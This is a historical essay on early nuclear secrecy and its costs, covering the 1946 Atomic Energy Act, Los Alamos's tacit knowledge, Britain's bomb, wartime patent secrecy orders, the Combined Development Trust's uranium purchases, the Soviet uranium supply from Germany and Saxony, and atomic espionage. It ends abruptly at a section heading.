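Someone who passed on restricted data to help a foreign nation could go to prison for up to 20 years. If the person also intended to injure the United States, the sentence could be life imprisonment or death, but only if the jury recommended it. Someone who passed on the data without intending to help a foreign nation, but with reason to believe it would, faced up to ten years. Before the Commission hired people or let contractors' staff see restricted data, the FBI had to investigate their character, associations and loyalty.

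Other clauses dealt with people, machines and materials. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The law banned anyone from exporting such material and made it illegal to "directly or indirectly engage" in producing it outside the United States, so an American engineer could not go abroad to help build a plutonium plant. Parliament had similarly tried to stop British craftsmen from taking their skills abroad, although Congress had far fewer people to watch.

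The Commission could also use such broad powers to protect itself. Harris reports that it secretly extended the "restricted" label to information that might have an "adverse effect" on its position. This included information about experiments in which American scientists injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without their knowledge or consent.

### Was there a secret worth keeping?

Congress passed this law after a year of argument. In November 1945, Groves told the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that he wanted an independent commission with complete authority over atomic energy, answerable only to Congress and the president. He thought the country needed domestic control regardless of any later agreement with other nations, partly to protect its "tremendous investment" in research.

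He also told the senators that the project was losing key people daily because it could not yet offer them a future. If experienced staff went back to their universities, the United States could lose some of its lead even if Soviet spies learned nothing.

Many of the scientists disliked the prospect of continued secrecy. Oppenheimer and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought it was contrary to scientific ideals. Edward Teller, who wanted bigger weapons and was far more hostile to the Soviet Union, had doubts because he thought secrecy would slow weapons development. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the case for secrecy.

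The claim that there was no secret worth keeping is strongest for the first two layers. The Soviet Union had good physicists, and American secrecy could not stop them from working out the principles of a bomb. The claim is weaker for the design and weakest for the production plants, where thousands of engineers had solved problems that the Smyth Report did not describe.

Groves was less confident in secrecy than his reputation suggests. In *Alex Wellerstein's Interview* (2013), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Wellerstein says that Groves expected the Soviets to need ten to twenty years to build a bomb, while most scientists expected three to five. Groves based his estimate mainly on his attempt to buy up the world's uranium, and partly on his low opinion of Soviet industry, though he accepted that Soviet science was good. So he and his critics disagreed more about how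 long another country would take to find the ore and build the factories than about how long the physics would stay secret.

A uranium enrichment plant is large, and nobody can make a bomb without fissile material. According to Wellerstein, Oppenheimer understood in 1945 that controlling such facilities could control the spread of the bomb even with incomplete secrecy or none. This required an international agreement, but the 1946 Atomic Energy Act banned exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that enforceable safeguards against military use were in place.

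Even temporary secrecy could be useful. If the Americans could keep the details of plutonium production secret for three years, a follower might waste money on the wrong process or build a plant that had to be rebuilt. The argument against secrecy was that the Americans would meanwhile learn less from one another and from foreigners. A small later example of this problem is controlled fusion, the attempt to get power from the reaction that drives the hydrogen bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union presented their secret fusion research at Geneva in 1958. The reviewer in Inference, who had heard a classified seminar on fusion at Los Alamos the year before, thinks the Russians had more to teach the Americans than the reverse.

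### What the physicists had underestimated

The history of Los Alamos gives some idea of how much of the work lay outside the published physics. In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures that laid out an essentially complete idea of the bomb. MacKenzie starts from these lectures and asks what the laboratory still had to do before the explosions of 1945.

The people involved expected designing the bomb to take very little work. Oppenheimer guessed in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory at Los Alamos had room for 38 physicists and assistants and five secretaries. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to go there, because once there was enough plutonium it would be easy to make a bomb. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had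 a technical staff of about 3,000.

Part of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but most of the work was harder than anyone had expected. The physicists thought they could get a gun from the military for the simpler design, in which one piece of material is fired into another. But no existing gun light enough for an aircraft could fire the piece fast enough, so Los Alamos designed most of the gun itself. In spring 1944, the staff found that plutonium from reactors gave off far more stray neutrons than the tiny samples tested earlier. In a gun, this plutonium would start to react too soon and fizzle, so they abandoned the plutonium gun in July.

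That left implosion, which depends heavily on the physics of fluids, a subject few of the staff knew well. Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist, supplied much of the physical intuition. The staff also had to learn to mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles, and to set it off at almost the same instant all over the sphere. The laboratory hired biologists, including an entomologist, for their skill in handling tiny samples of plutonium.

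Good documents would have saved a follower some of this work, though they help more with finding a method than with learning the skill to carry it out. A follower that read that reactor plutonium ruins a gun design could go straight to implosion, which might save the year or so that Los Alamos spent finding out. But its workers would still have to learn how to cast the explosive, even with the correct recipe.

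MacKenzie and Spinardi based their 1995 argument on this kind of evidence and on interviews with weapons designers. By the 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said that some of their knowledge was still not written down. One said that the programs explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 per cent. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured size of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They needed judgement to decide when to trust the program, and the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

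I would be wary of that evidence on its own, as I would be of any profession's account of how hard its job is.

 

Spinardi later acknowledged in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (1998) that the importance of tacit knowledge is always open to debate and that people's positions tend to follow their interests. Designers in the 1990s had reason to stress judgement and testing, because a ban on nuclear tests threatened both. They were also describing modern weapons, which are harder to model than the bombs of 1945. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

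### Britain's bomb

Britain is a useful comparison because, unlike the Soviet Union, it had people who had helped to build the American bomb. Opinions of the British contribution have ranged from "crucial" to "practically nil" (Lee 2022, *Crucial?*). But several British scientists had worked on the design tested in New Mexico, and they took home experience as well as facts.

During the war, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue the collaboration after victory. The 1946 act made no exception for allies, so it ended the collaboration. In January 1947 a small cabinet committee decided that Britain would build its own bomb, and Britain tested one off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

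| Programme | Starting point | First test | Time taken | Main source of American design knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941, Roosevelt's initial approval | July 1945 | 45 months | Its own work |
| Soviet Union | August 1945, Special Committee | August 1949 | 48 months | Espionage |
| Britain | January 1947, cabinet committee's decision | October 1952 | 69 months | Scientists who had been at Los Alamos |

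The table's starting points are not quite equivalent. Britain had begun work on plutonium production in February 1946, so the table if anything understates how long Britain took. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the British also tried to copy the New Mexico bomb, but ran into many practical problems and ended up with a significantly different design.

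They treat this as evidence for tacit knowledge, but the timing fits poorly. If experience at Los Alamos was so valuable, Britain should have been faster than the Soviet Union, yet it took 21 months longer. The most likely explanation is that Britain was held up by plutonium production rather than bomb design. Its first large plutonium reactor, at Windscale in north-west England, did not start until October 1950, nearly four years into a programme that took less than six, and a complete bomb design could not have made it start sooner.

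Drawings of the American reactors might have helped Britain. British scientists had worked mainly on design and had seen little of the American plutonium works, so the McMahon Act withheld the knowledge they most needed. At the American pace of 45 months, Britain would have tested in October 1950, two years earlier than it did. The act does not explain all of that delay, because Britain was also short of money, materials and engineers after the war. With full American help, though, Britain might have beaten the American pace.

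Congress eventually loosened the rule. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Commission to share some restricted data with other nations under tight conditions, but by then Britain was less than a year from its test.

### What secrecy cost American inventors

The best evidence on how secrecy harms the leader comes from outside the atomic project. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the orders the US Patent Office used to keep inventions secret during the Second World War. An inventor who received one could not disclose or patent the invention and could not appeal. Disclosing it could be punished with two years in prison. The inventor could offer the invention to the government and might be paid later.

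The Patent Office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one application in 25. They dealt with radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and many other subjects. At the height of the war, they covered more than half of the applications in the most sensitive fields. The office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

Gross could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials chose the more important inventions. Secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. He used the mass cancellation instead. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in early 1945 stayed secret for months. If secrecy did harm, the earlier inventions should have suffered more. In simplified form, his equation is:

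Y = βₜ·Secret + γ·Secret + field-and-year effects + grant-year effects + ε

Y is whether a later patent cited the invention, and Secret is 1 if the invention was under a secrecy order and 0 if not. γ measures the difference between secret and other inventions filed in 1940, and βₜ measures how that difference changed for inventions filed in year t. Gross also controlled separately for inventions that officials considered for secrecy but did not place under an order.

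Among firms and inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after these adjustments. The gap was largest for citations by inventions filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-on invention. Other inventors eventually built on the work, but they started late. He found no such effect for the research office's contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with one another.

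Firms with a high share of secret applications in a field were also more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and for those without government research contracts. Patent records cannot show whether these firms gave up the research or just stopped applying for patents, although Gross thinks the pattern among small firms suggests less research.

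To study commercial use, he searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About one in ten terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. This suggests that secrecy delayed the sale of new products by a few years, though the evidence comes from only one firm.

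The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross tracked 1,143 new word stems from wartime patent titles, such as "radar", in other patents and in books that Google had scanned. Words from secret patents were no more common than other new words before 1945, and then their use jumped. The general end of wartime censorship may explain part of the jump, but words from inventions that officials had considered keeping secret and left open showed no similar jump in books.

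Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945, so his figures do not apply directly to the bomb. Longer secrecy should have done more harm to follow-on invention. But most atomic research was done under government contract, and he found no loss of citations among contractors. The 1946 act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or fissionable material and put the production plants under government control. These measures would have kept private firms out even if the technical details had been public.

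His test of effectiveness detects only information that reached print. This limit matters even more for the bomb, because the most damaging atomic leaks of the 1940s went from project employees to Soviet intelligence officers without appearing in any book or patent.

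## Buying up the raw material: the Combined Development Trust

A follower that steals a bomb design still needs uranium, either to enrich or to turn into plutonium in a reactor. General Groves therefore tried to control the ore as well as the documents. He worked through the Combined Development Trust, which he chaired and which Roosevelt and Churchill set up on 13 June 1944. A footnote in the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of the United States Members* (1952) says the Trust's task was to secure and develop supplies of uranium and thorium outside the United States, Britain and the Dominions (self-governing Commonwealth countries such as Canada and South Africa). A reactor can convert thorium, a more common metal, into uranium-233, another possible bomb material. Groves reported to the Combined Policy Committee, through which the American, British and Canadian governments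 managed their atomic cooperation.

Groves wanted the Trust to supply the Manhattan Project and to keep ore from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. The two aims overlapped, since ore used in an American reactor was unavailable for a Soviet one. This makes the effect of denial hard to isolate, because the Americans would have bought much of the same ore even without a rival.

### Finding and buying the ore

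Groves first had to find out where the world's uranium was. The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes a secret survey called the Murray Hill Area project, whose staff went through tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. To hide the cost from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, and he passed it on to the survey and the Trust.

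The Trust's main success was in the Belgian Congo, by far the largest producer at the time. Belgium agreed in September 1944 to sell the output of the Shinkolobwe mine only to the United States and Britain. (The Nuclear Museum dates the deal to 1945.) The Trust and its member governments got less elsewhere:

| Country | Main material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | Rich uranium ore | Exclusive rights to the output |
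| Brazil | Thorium | A promise in 1945 to keep it from the Soviet Union; offers of ore by 1952 |
| Netherlands | Uranium and thorium | A similar promise in 1945 |
| India | Thorium | An embargo that American envoys were still trying to break in 1952 |
| Sweden | Low-grade uranium | No contract; Sweden kept control of its own exports |
| South Africa | Low-grade uranium in gold ore | No commitment in 1945; a treatment plant in operation from 1952 |

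By 1952 the Americans were bargaining for Indian thorium that they hardly needed. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of the committee's American members that his tentative target was a stockpile of 2,000 tons of thorium oxide. Half of that was already in slag dumps behind a chemical plant near Chicago. Brazil and South Africa could probably supply 16,500 tons of monazite, a mineral that contains thorium, over three years. At 5 per cent thorium oxide, this would yield 825 tons, most of the other half.

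Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, still wanted options to buy the Indian monazite pre-emptively. Officials at the meeting agreed to offer to buy up to 1,000 tons a year and to seek a written promise that India would not ship any to communist countries. This was almost purely preclusive buying, though Lovett also wanted to keep India's goodwill and thought the weapons programme might one day need the thorium.

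It probably did little to hold back the Soviet Union. Dean pointed out that converting 2,000 tons of thorium would use up about 2,000 tons of uranium-235, which is itself a bomb material. A follower would need a large supply of uranium before it could make use of thorium.

### Groves's letter of December 1945

On 3 December 1945 Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, on how much of the world's supply the "Trust group of nations" controlled. His answer depended heavily on what counted as supply:

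| What Groves was measuring | Controlled by the Trust group | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% (countries not named) |
| Large lower-grade uranium deposits that could soon be worked commercially | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large low-grade uranium deposits that might be worked in ten years or more, regardless of cost | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Russia and Argentina) |
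| World supply of thorium | About 65% (India and Brazil) | About 35% (countries not named) |

The Nuclear Museum gives the first figure as 97 per cent of the world's uranium ore, but Groves's 97 per cent covered only mines that were already working. If another country was willing to wait and ignore the cost, most of the ore he knew of was outside the Trust's reach.

"Controlled" also overstated the position for some of it, because the 60 per cent belonged to the South African government, which had not agreed to sell. Less than two weeks after the letter, Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, asked his South African counterpart Jan Smuts for an option on all the uranium South Africa could spare. *Uranium politics of gatekeeping* (Asuelime, 2013) quotes Smuts's reply that no government could commit itself to "an obligation the implications of which none can foresee".

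Groves called the figures rough approximations and told Patterson that complete commercial and political control of the world's uranium and thorium was impossible. He wanted the information kept secret even from American citizens, who might try to profit from it.

He thought that only Russia, and possibly Sweden, had the ore and the industry to challenge the Trust's position in the near future. Russia's ore was far inferior and probably could not be made available "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He also thought new deposits might turn up in China, Manchuria or Portuguese West Africa, but these places lacked the industry to use them. He based all of this on the assumption that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium.

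The letter does not mention Czechoslovakia or Germany. Ten days earlier, Czechoslovakia had secretly agreed to sell its uranium only to the Soviet Union, and a Soviet-led team had been assigned in September to search for ore in Saxony. The Soviet Union already had a uranium stock of well over 100 tons.

### The German stock

According to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000), the main Soviet atomic laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. The Soviet Union had bought about 300 kilograms of uranium compounds and a little metal from the United States in 1943. Groves allowed the sale because refusing it might have revealed to the Soviets how far the American project had got, and because he hoped to trace the shipment to their laboratory.

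Soviet search teams reached Berlin in the first days of May 1945. One of them found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide at the Auer company's plant in Oranienburg, north of the city. American bombers had hit the plant heavily that March at Groves's request, to keep it out of Soviet hands.

Two physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, went looking for more. At a former paint factory in Berlin they found records of several hundred tons of uranium but could not tell where it had gone. Soviet military counterintelligence arrested a manager of the firm that had shipped it, and overnight he named a town, Neustadt. Germany had about twenty towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. The physicists went to nine before they reached Neustadt-Glewe, where they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a tannery's warehouse.

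Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, reported in 1946 that the search had brought back 300 tons of uranium oxide and other uranium compounds. Oleynikov thinks this agrees with estimates of the two big finds, but the amounts he gives for them total only about 200 tons. There may also have been smaller finds, or Kurchatov's total may be too high.

### How much uranium the first bomb needed

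Kurchatov's first research reactor took 46 tons of uranium. The first load of the production reactor in the Urals, which made the plutonium for the bomb, was 150 tons. To compare these with the seized stock, one has to take off the weight of the oxygen in the oxide. An American analysis from about 1946, in an online archive run by the human-rights group ICAAD, equates 695.6 tons of oxide with about 590 tons of uranium, or 85 per cent. So:

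Uranium in the seized stock = 300 × 0.85 = 255 tons

Needed for both reactors = 46 + 150 = 196 tons

Left over = 255 − 196 = 59 tons

The margin allows for some losses in purification. It also allows for the "other compounds" containing less uranium than the oxide, since the stock needed to average only 65 per cent uranium to supply both reactors. But if the total was really 200 tons, it contained about 170 tons of uranium, enough for either reactor but 26 tons short of the amount needed for both. Oleynikov concludes that the German uranium was enough to run both reactors at first, and adds that it continued to dominate their fuel after that.

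Even the lower figure is well above Groves's minimum of 100 tons. He was measuring the Trust's share of the market, while the Soviet project depended on reaching a fixed quantity:

Waiting time = (uranium needed − stock in hand) ÷ yearly supply open to the follower

Suppose the world's mines produced 1,000 tons of uranium a year and the Trust took 97 per cent. A follower that needed 196 tons and had six (contained in seven tons of oxide) could get 30 tons a year and would wait more than six years. If the Trust raised its share to 99 per cent, the wait would be 19 years. On these assumptions Groves's confidence looks reasonable. But a follower with 255 tons in barrels would not have to wait, whatever the Trust's share. The calculation also holds only if the follower cannot open mines of its own.

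### Mines in Czechoslovakia, Saxony and Central Asia

The Soviet Union opened mines in three regions. The best known was Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, where Marie and Pierre Curie had got the ore for their work on radium. In *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, Zeman describes the secret treaty of 23 November 1945, which gave the Soviet Union a long-term exclusive right to buy Czechoslovak uranium at the cost of production plus a normal profit. Zeman notes that the treaty resembled the Belgian agreement of September 1944 and suggests that the Soviets, who knew about that agreement through espionage, may have used it as a model.

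The treaty embarrassed the Czechoslovak government almost at once. In January 1946 Jan Masaryk, the foreign minister, told the United Nations he hoped that none of his country's uranium would be used in weapons of mass destruction. His colleagues in Prague had just promised the uranium to Moscow, and they cabled him in alarm.

Production at Jáchymov was disorganised. In August 1947 the mines met only 60 per cent of their plan. Of the 7,966 people working there in 1948, 3,563 were German prisoners of war, and from 1949 the government sent in Czechoslovak convicts, many of them political prisoners.

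Saxony was the bigger surprise. The Soviets began searching the German side of the same mountains in September 1945 and started mining in April 1946. A chronology by Wismut, the German company that now cleans up the old mines, puts the first year's output at 17.2 tons of uranium. According to *Wismut region, Germany*, a page by an anti-nuclear campaign, the region was the Soviet Union's most important source by 1947. The figures below are in tons of uranium, with oxide converted at 85 per cent:

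| Source | Date | Uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet laboratory's own stock | May 1945 | 6 |
| Seized in Germany | 1945 | Up to 255 |
| Mined in Saxony | 1946 | 17 |
| Mined in Saxony | 1947 | 145 |
| Mined in Saxony | 1950 | Over 1,000 |

This growth depended on a huge workforce, which peaked at around 200,000 in 1950–51, when each worker accounted for only about five kilograms of uranium a year. In 1967, its best year, Wismut mined 7,110 tons with a workforce that its *State within the GDR state* puts at about 45,000, or nearly 160 kilograms per worker. Wismut's *The wild years* describes poor working conditions, destructive mining and complete disregard for the environment in a densely populated region in the early years. Groves had been right that Russia could catch up only by disregarding costs, but he took that as a reason to think it unlikely.

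Central Asia had the oldest Soviet mines and the least promising ore. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) explains that Soviet geologists had known of uranium there for decades, but that it cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal and had no use that justified the expense. The country had only 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940. A large search in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new, and the secret police, who ran the labour camps, then took over the mines. *Analysis of the Size and Quality of Uranium Inventories in Russia* (Bukharin, 1996) states that Soviet uranium production began in 1945 at the Taboshar deposit in Tajikistan, and grew as Taboshar expanded and other fairly small deposits opened.

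The West knew little of this. When the British banker Charles Hambro asked about the Jáchymov mines in March 1946, Czech officials assured him they were not exporting the ore. Washington had learned of the treaty by early 1947. But a British intelligence assessment in the History Commons collection, apparently from the late 1940s, shows that analysts still did not know how far a lack of uranium might limit Soviet bomb output.

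### How much time the shortage cost the Soviets

Khariton later said Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the project a year. This account is second-hand, and Khariton had helped find the uranium, so he had some reason to remember it as important. But Kurchatov also wrote in his 1946 report that the find had substantially changed the situation for all the uranium installations.

The output figures for Saxony allow a rough check. The research reactor started in December 1946. Without the German stock, the Soviets would have had about 23 tons by then from their own reserve and the Saxon mines, half of what the reactor needed. At the average rate for 1947, Saxony would have supplied the other half in about two more months. The total would have reached 168 tons by the end of 1947 and the 196 tons needed for both reactors by about March 1948, before the production reactor started in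 June.

This leaves out Czech and Central Asian ore, so uranium might have been mined sooner. But the Soviets still had to learn to turn ore and concentrate into metal pure enough for a reactor, and the German oxide let them begin in 1945 instead of 1947. I estimate that it saved them between a few months and Kurchatov's figure of a year.

 

The shortage certainly slowed the project before then. Mellor writes that it held up the bomb programme during the war and for the first few years after it, which fits Chernyshev's view of the period before August 1945. But it is doubtful how much of the shortage the Trust caused. When it signed the Congo contract in September 1944, the Soviet project was still very small, and the Soviet Union had shown no sign of trying to buy ore by the hundred tons. After the war, the American and British programmes could have used nearly all the Congo's ore. Lovett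 recalled in 1952 that ore had been the limiting factor in earlier expansions of the American programme.

If there had been no Trust and the Soviets could have bid for Congo ore in late 1945, they might have built up their stock faster. But they already had enough for their first two reactors, so more ore would have brought their first bomb forward only if they could also have built the reactors sooner. The Trust's purchases therefore probably delayed that first bomb by a few months at most, and possibly not at all.

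The purchases may have mattered more for the size of the Soviet arsenal. By Bukharin's estimates, the Soviet Union eventually put about 410,000 tons of natural uranium through its reactors to make 177 tons of plutonium for weapons, or about 2.3 tons for each kilogram. At that rate, the 19 kilograms the Soviets had at the end of 1949 would have taken about 44 tons of uranium. To match the 950 kilograms American reactors had made by then, they would have needed about 2,200 tons, far more than they had seized. The early reactors may have used uranium at a different rate, so these figures are only rough. Bukharin considers the uranium shortage a major constraint on the Soviet programme until new mining centres opened in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Siberia in the 1960s and early 1970s.

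Zeman argues that the uranium at Jáchymov was one reason Stalin decided to bind Czechoslovakia more closely to the Soviet Union. Stalin had other reasons to want control of the country, and uranium is unlikely to have been decisive. Unlike Germany during the wolfram purchases, the Soviet Union faced no blockade, and its army was already in Saxony and Czechoslovakia.

### Why uranium proved plentiful

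At the end of the war, geologists believed that uranium was rare and that most of it lay in a few rich deposits. *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco* (Adamson, 2017) identifies these as Shinkolobwe, Jáchymov and Port Radium in Canada. But before 1939 uranium had been little more than a waste product of radium mining, so few people had looked for it, and the estimates were based on the places where radium had been worth mining.

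The analysis in the ICAAD archive identified the flaw in 1946 or soon after, arguing that mining and extracting uranium made up so small a part of a bomb's cost that poor ores were usable. If ore is, say, 5 per cent of the cost of a bomb, then ore that is ten times as expensive raises the total by only 45 per cent, which a government that badly wants bombs will pay. The analysis also thought it hardly conceivable that the Soviet Union, with its huge territory, would find no more workable deposits. But it underestimated Czechoslovakia, expecting that even a strained effort could not raise output much above the pre-war 15 to 20 tons of oxide a year. By 1992 the Czech lands had produced a total of about 100,000 tons of uranium.

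Once states paid for prospecting, prospectors found uranium fairly quickly. Uranium is radioactive, so a prospector with a Geiger counter can detect it without digging. A Soviet history of uranium geology held by DTIC, the US Defense Department's technical library, lists new deposits found before 1950 in Ukraine, the northern Caucasus and Central Asia. Prospectors found more than 20,000 deposits in North America alone, according to Hansen in *Мировые запасы урана* ("World uranium reserves"), and by 1959 world output had reached 34,000 tons a year.

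Chemistry mattered as much as prospecting. South Africa's uranium was mixed in small amounts with its gold ore, and nobody could extract it efficiently until laboratories in four countries worked out a method by mid-1947. The United States devoted considerable resources to this work because it wanted the ore, but it also helped to undermine the Trust's original premise, because better methods for processing poor ore made ownership of the rich mines less important.

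Groves's assumption that uranium was scarce was reasonable in 1945 but no longer accurate by 1955. Buying up the known deposits could work only until others found new ones, and the high prices governments offered for uranium gave them a strong incentive to look.

### Quarrels among the allies

Britain and Canada together paid for half of the Trust's purchases, but during the war all the uranium went to the United States. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records Britain's complaint that this would leave it with no reserve for its own programme. In the spring of 1946 the British members proposed that half of everything received since Japan's surrender go to the United States and half to Britain and Canada. Britain got a large share of that year's Congo ore, but Asuelime thinks it used up most of its bargaining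 power to do so.

That power came largely from South Africa. British officials assumed that Smuts, a firm supporter of the Commonwealth, would let them control his country's uranium. When the British ambassador in Washington suggested placing it under joint Anglo-American control at once, London replied that it was "much too valuable a card" to throw away. Groves wanted precisely that card. At talks in Washington in November 1945, he demanded that Britain bring all Commonwealth uranium and thorium under the Trust as the price of a new agreement. (Asuelime gives the year as 1946, but the talks were in 1945.)

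The British accepted, offering ore they did not own in the hope of getting technical information in return. But the memorandum that came out of the talks distinguished basic science from the design and operation of plants, and the Americans did not feel obliged to share information about the plants. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made sharing harder still, and Britain did not get the information it had hoped for.

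Smuts wanted dollars and American mining investment, and saw no reason why South Africa should not sell some uranium directly to the United States. He told the British in May 1946 that they could have uranium, but did not commit to an amount.

The Americans also used their position against France, which had its own atomic programme. In 1950 France was about to supply uranium to Norway in a deal that would have given the French access to Norwegian heavy water, which is used in reactors. Adamson recounts how American officials persuaded Britain to offer Norway some Dutch uranium instead, which kept France out of the deal.

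Three years later the Americans made a secret agreement with France to look for uranium in Morocco, then a French protectorate, and hid it from the British. They paid most of the cost and shared their prospecting methods with French geologists, but the search had found almost no uranium by the time it ended in 1955.

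## How the Soviet Union built a bomb by 1949: espionage and its own effort

Besides obtaining uranium ore, the Soviet project had to build reactors, extract plutonium from their fuel, turn the plutonium into metal and design a bomb around it. Spies helped with some of this work and are commonly said to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. That estimate can be right only if the stolen documents shortened tasks that were holding up the rest of the project.

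### From a small laboratory to a test

Soviet physicists were not far behind their Western colleagues when Germany invaded in June 1941. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, had just calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. That July, Britain's secret MAUD committee put the figure at 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms. David Holloway, a Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, traces both lines of work to the same published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018).

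The German invasion stopped most Soviet nuclear research. In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist, warned Stalin in a letter that British and American papers on fission had almost stopped appearing, probably because the work had become secret and was aimed at a bomb. That September, after a report of German work on a bomb, Stalin ordered a study of whether one could be built.

Igor Kurchatov's Laboratory No. 2 opened in Moscow in April 1943. It still had fewer than 100 staff in the spring of 1945, when many of its scientists were searching Germany for uranium and equipment. In May, Kurchatov and Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, asked for about 400 more people.

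The bombing of Hiroshima led the Soviet Union to expand its bomb project. The decree of 20 August 1945 set up the Special Committee under Beria and a new directorate to manage the plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and to spare no expense.

The later Soviet milestones can be compared with the American ones. The Soviet dates come from *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996), a report by two American weapons scientists on a reunion of Soviet bomb veterans. The date for the American production reactor is the one usually given.

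| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction, in an experimental reactor | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 |
| First large plutonium reactor starts | September 1944 | 10 June 1948 |
| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 |
| Chain reaction to large reactor | Almost 22 months | Over 17 months |
| Large reactor to test | Under 10 months | Over 14 months |

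The Americans took 31 months to get from a chain reaction to a bomb, and the Soviets took almost the same time, 32 months. The Soviets were about four months quicker to build the large reactor but about five months slower to get from there to a bomb, partly because they had only one reactor making plutonium, while the Americans had three by early 1945.

The Soviet bomb was late by the project's own schedule, though Americans thought the Soviet Union had been very fast. Kurchatov's first target was 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that the project would miss it. Holloway mentions trouble with plutonium production and uranium enrichment. He recalls that the first production reactor had to close for a year, but the shutdown must have been much shorter, because irradiated fuel was already reaching the chemists six months after the reactor started.

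### What the spies supplied

Soviet intelligence had sources in Britain, Canada and the United States. Most of the details below come from OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history by the US energy department.

| Source | Where | When | What the source supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross (probably) | British government | Autumn 1941 | The MAUD report |
| Klaus Fuchs | British project, then Los Alamos | From late 1941, with a break in 1944 | British research, then a detailed description of the plutonium bomb |
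| Theodore Hall | Los Alamos | From November 1944 | Implosion and other parts of the design |
| David Greenglass | Los Alamos | From 1944 | What he learned as a machinist on implosion work |
| Alan Nunn May | Canadian reactor project | February 1945 | What he had learned in Canada and on visits to the Chicago reactor laboratory |
| Oscar Seborer | Los Alamos | Mid-1940s | Something about the bomb, though the details are still unclear |

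According to another Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, British sources gave Moscow most of what it knew about the Manhattan Project for a couple of years early on, because Roosevelt and Churchill had partly merged their countries' programmes. Cairncross was private secretary to a minister who saw some of the MAUD discussions. In 1993 he denied passing on the MAUD report.

Fuchs was a German-born physicist and a communist who went to Los Alamos with the British scientists and joined its Theoretical Division. He continued to pass secrets occasionally after returning to Britain in 1946, and he confessed in January 1950. Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, also volunteered to spy. He supplied less than Fuchs, but the Soviets could check Fuchs's information against his. Greenglass sent information through his wife Ruth to his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who passed it on. None of the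 three knew that the others were spying.

The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified Seborer only in 2019. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) repeats a claim by one of his associates that he gave the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Klehr and Haynes were still waiting for the government to declassify files that would show what his job was, so it is impossible to tell whether he added anything to what Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviets.

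Soviet intelligence also had contacts at the production sites. A source called Quantum supplied information on uranium enrichment in the summer of 1943, and a physicist codenamed Mar moved that October to Hanford, where the Americans made their plutonium. But Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in London during the war, told the veterans' reunion that practical know-how was much harder to get. Reed and Kramish report that the details of how to process reactor fuel, work the metals or make the weapon parts were virtually impossible to steal.

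### How Kurchatov used the material

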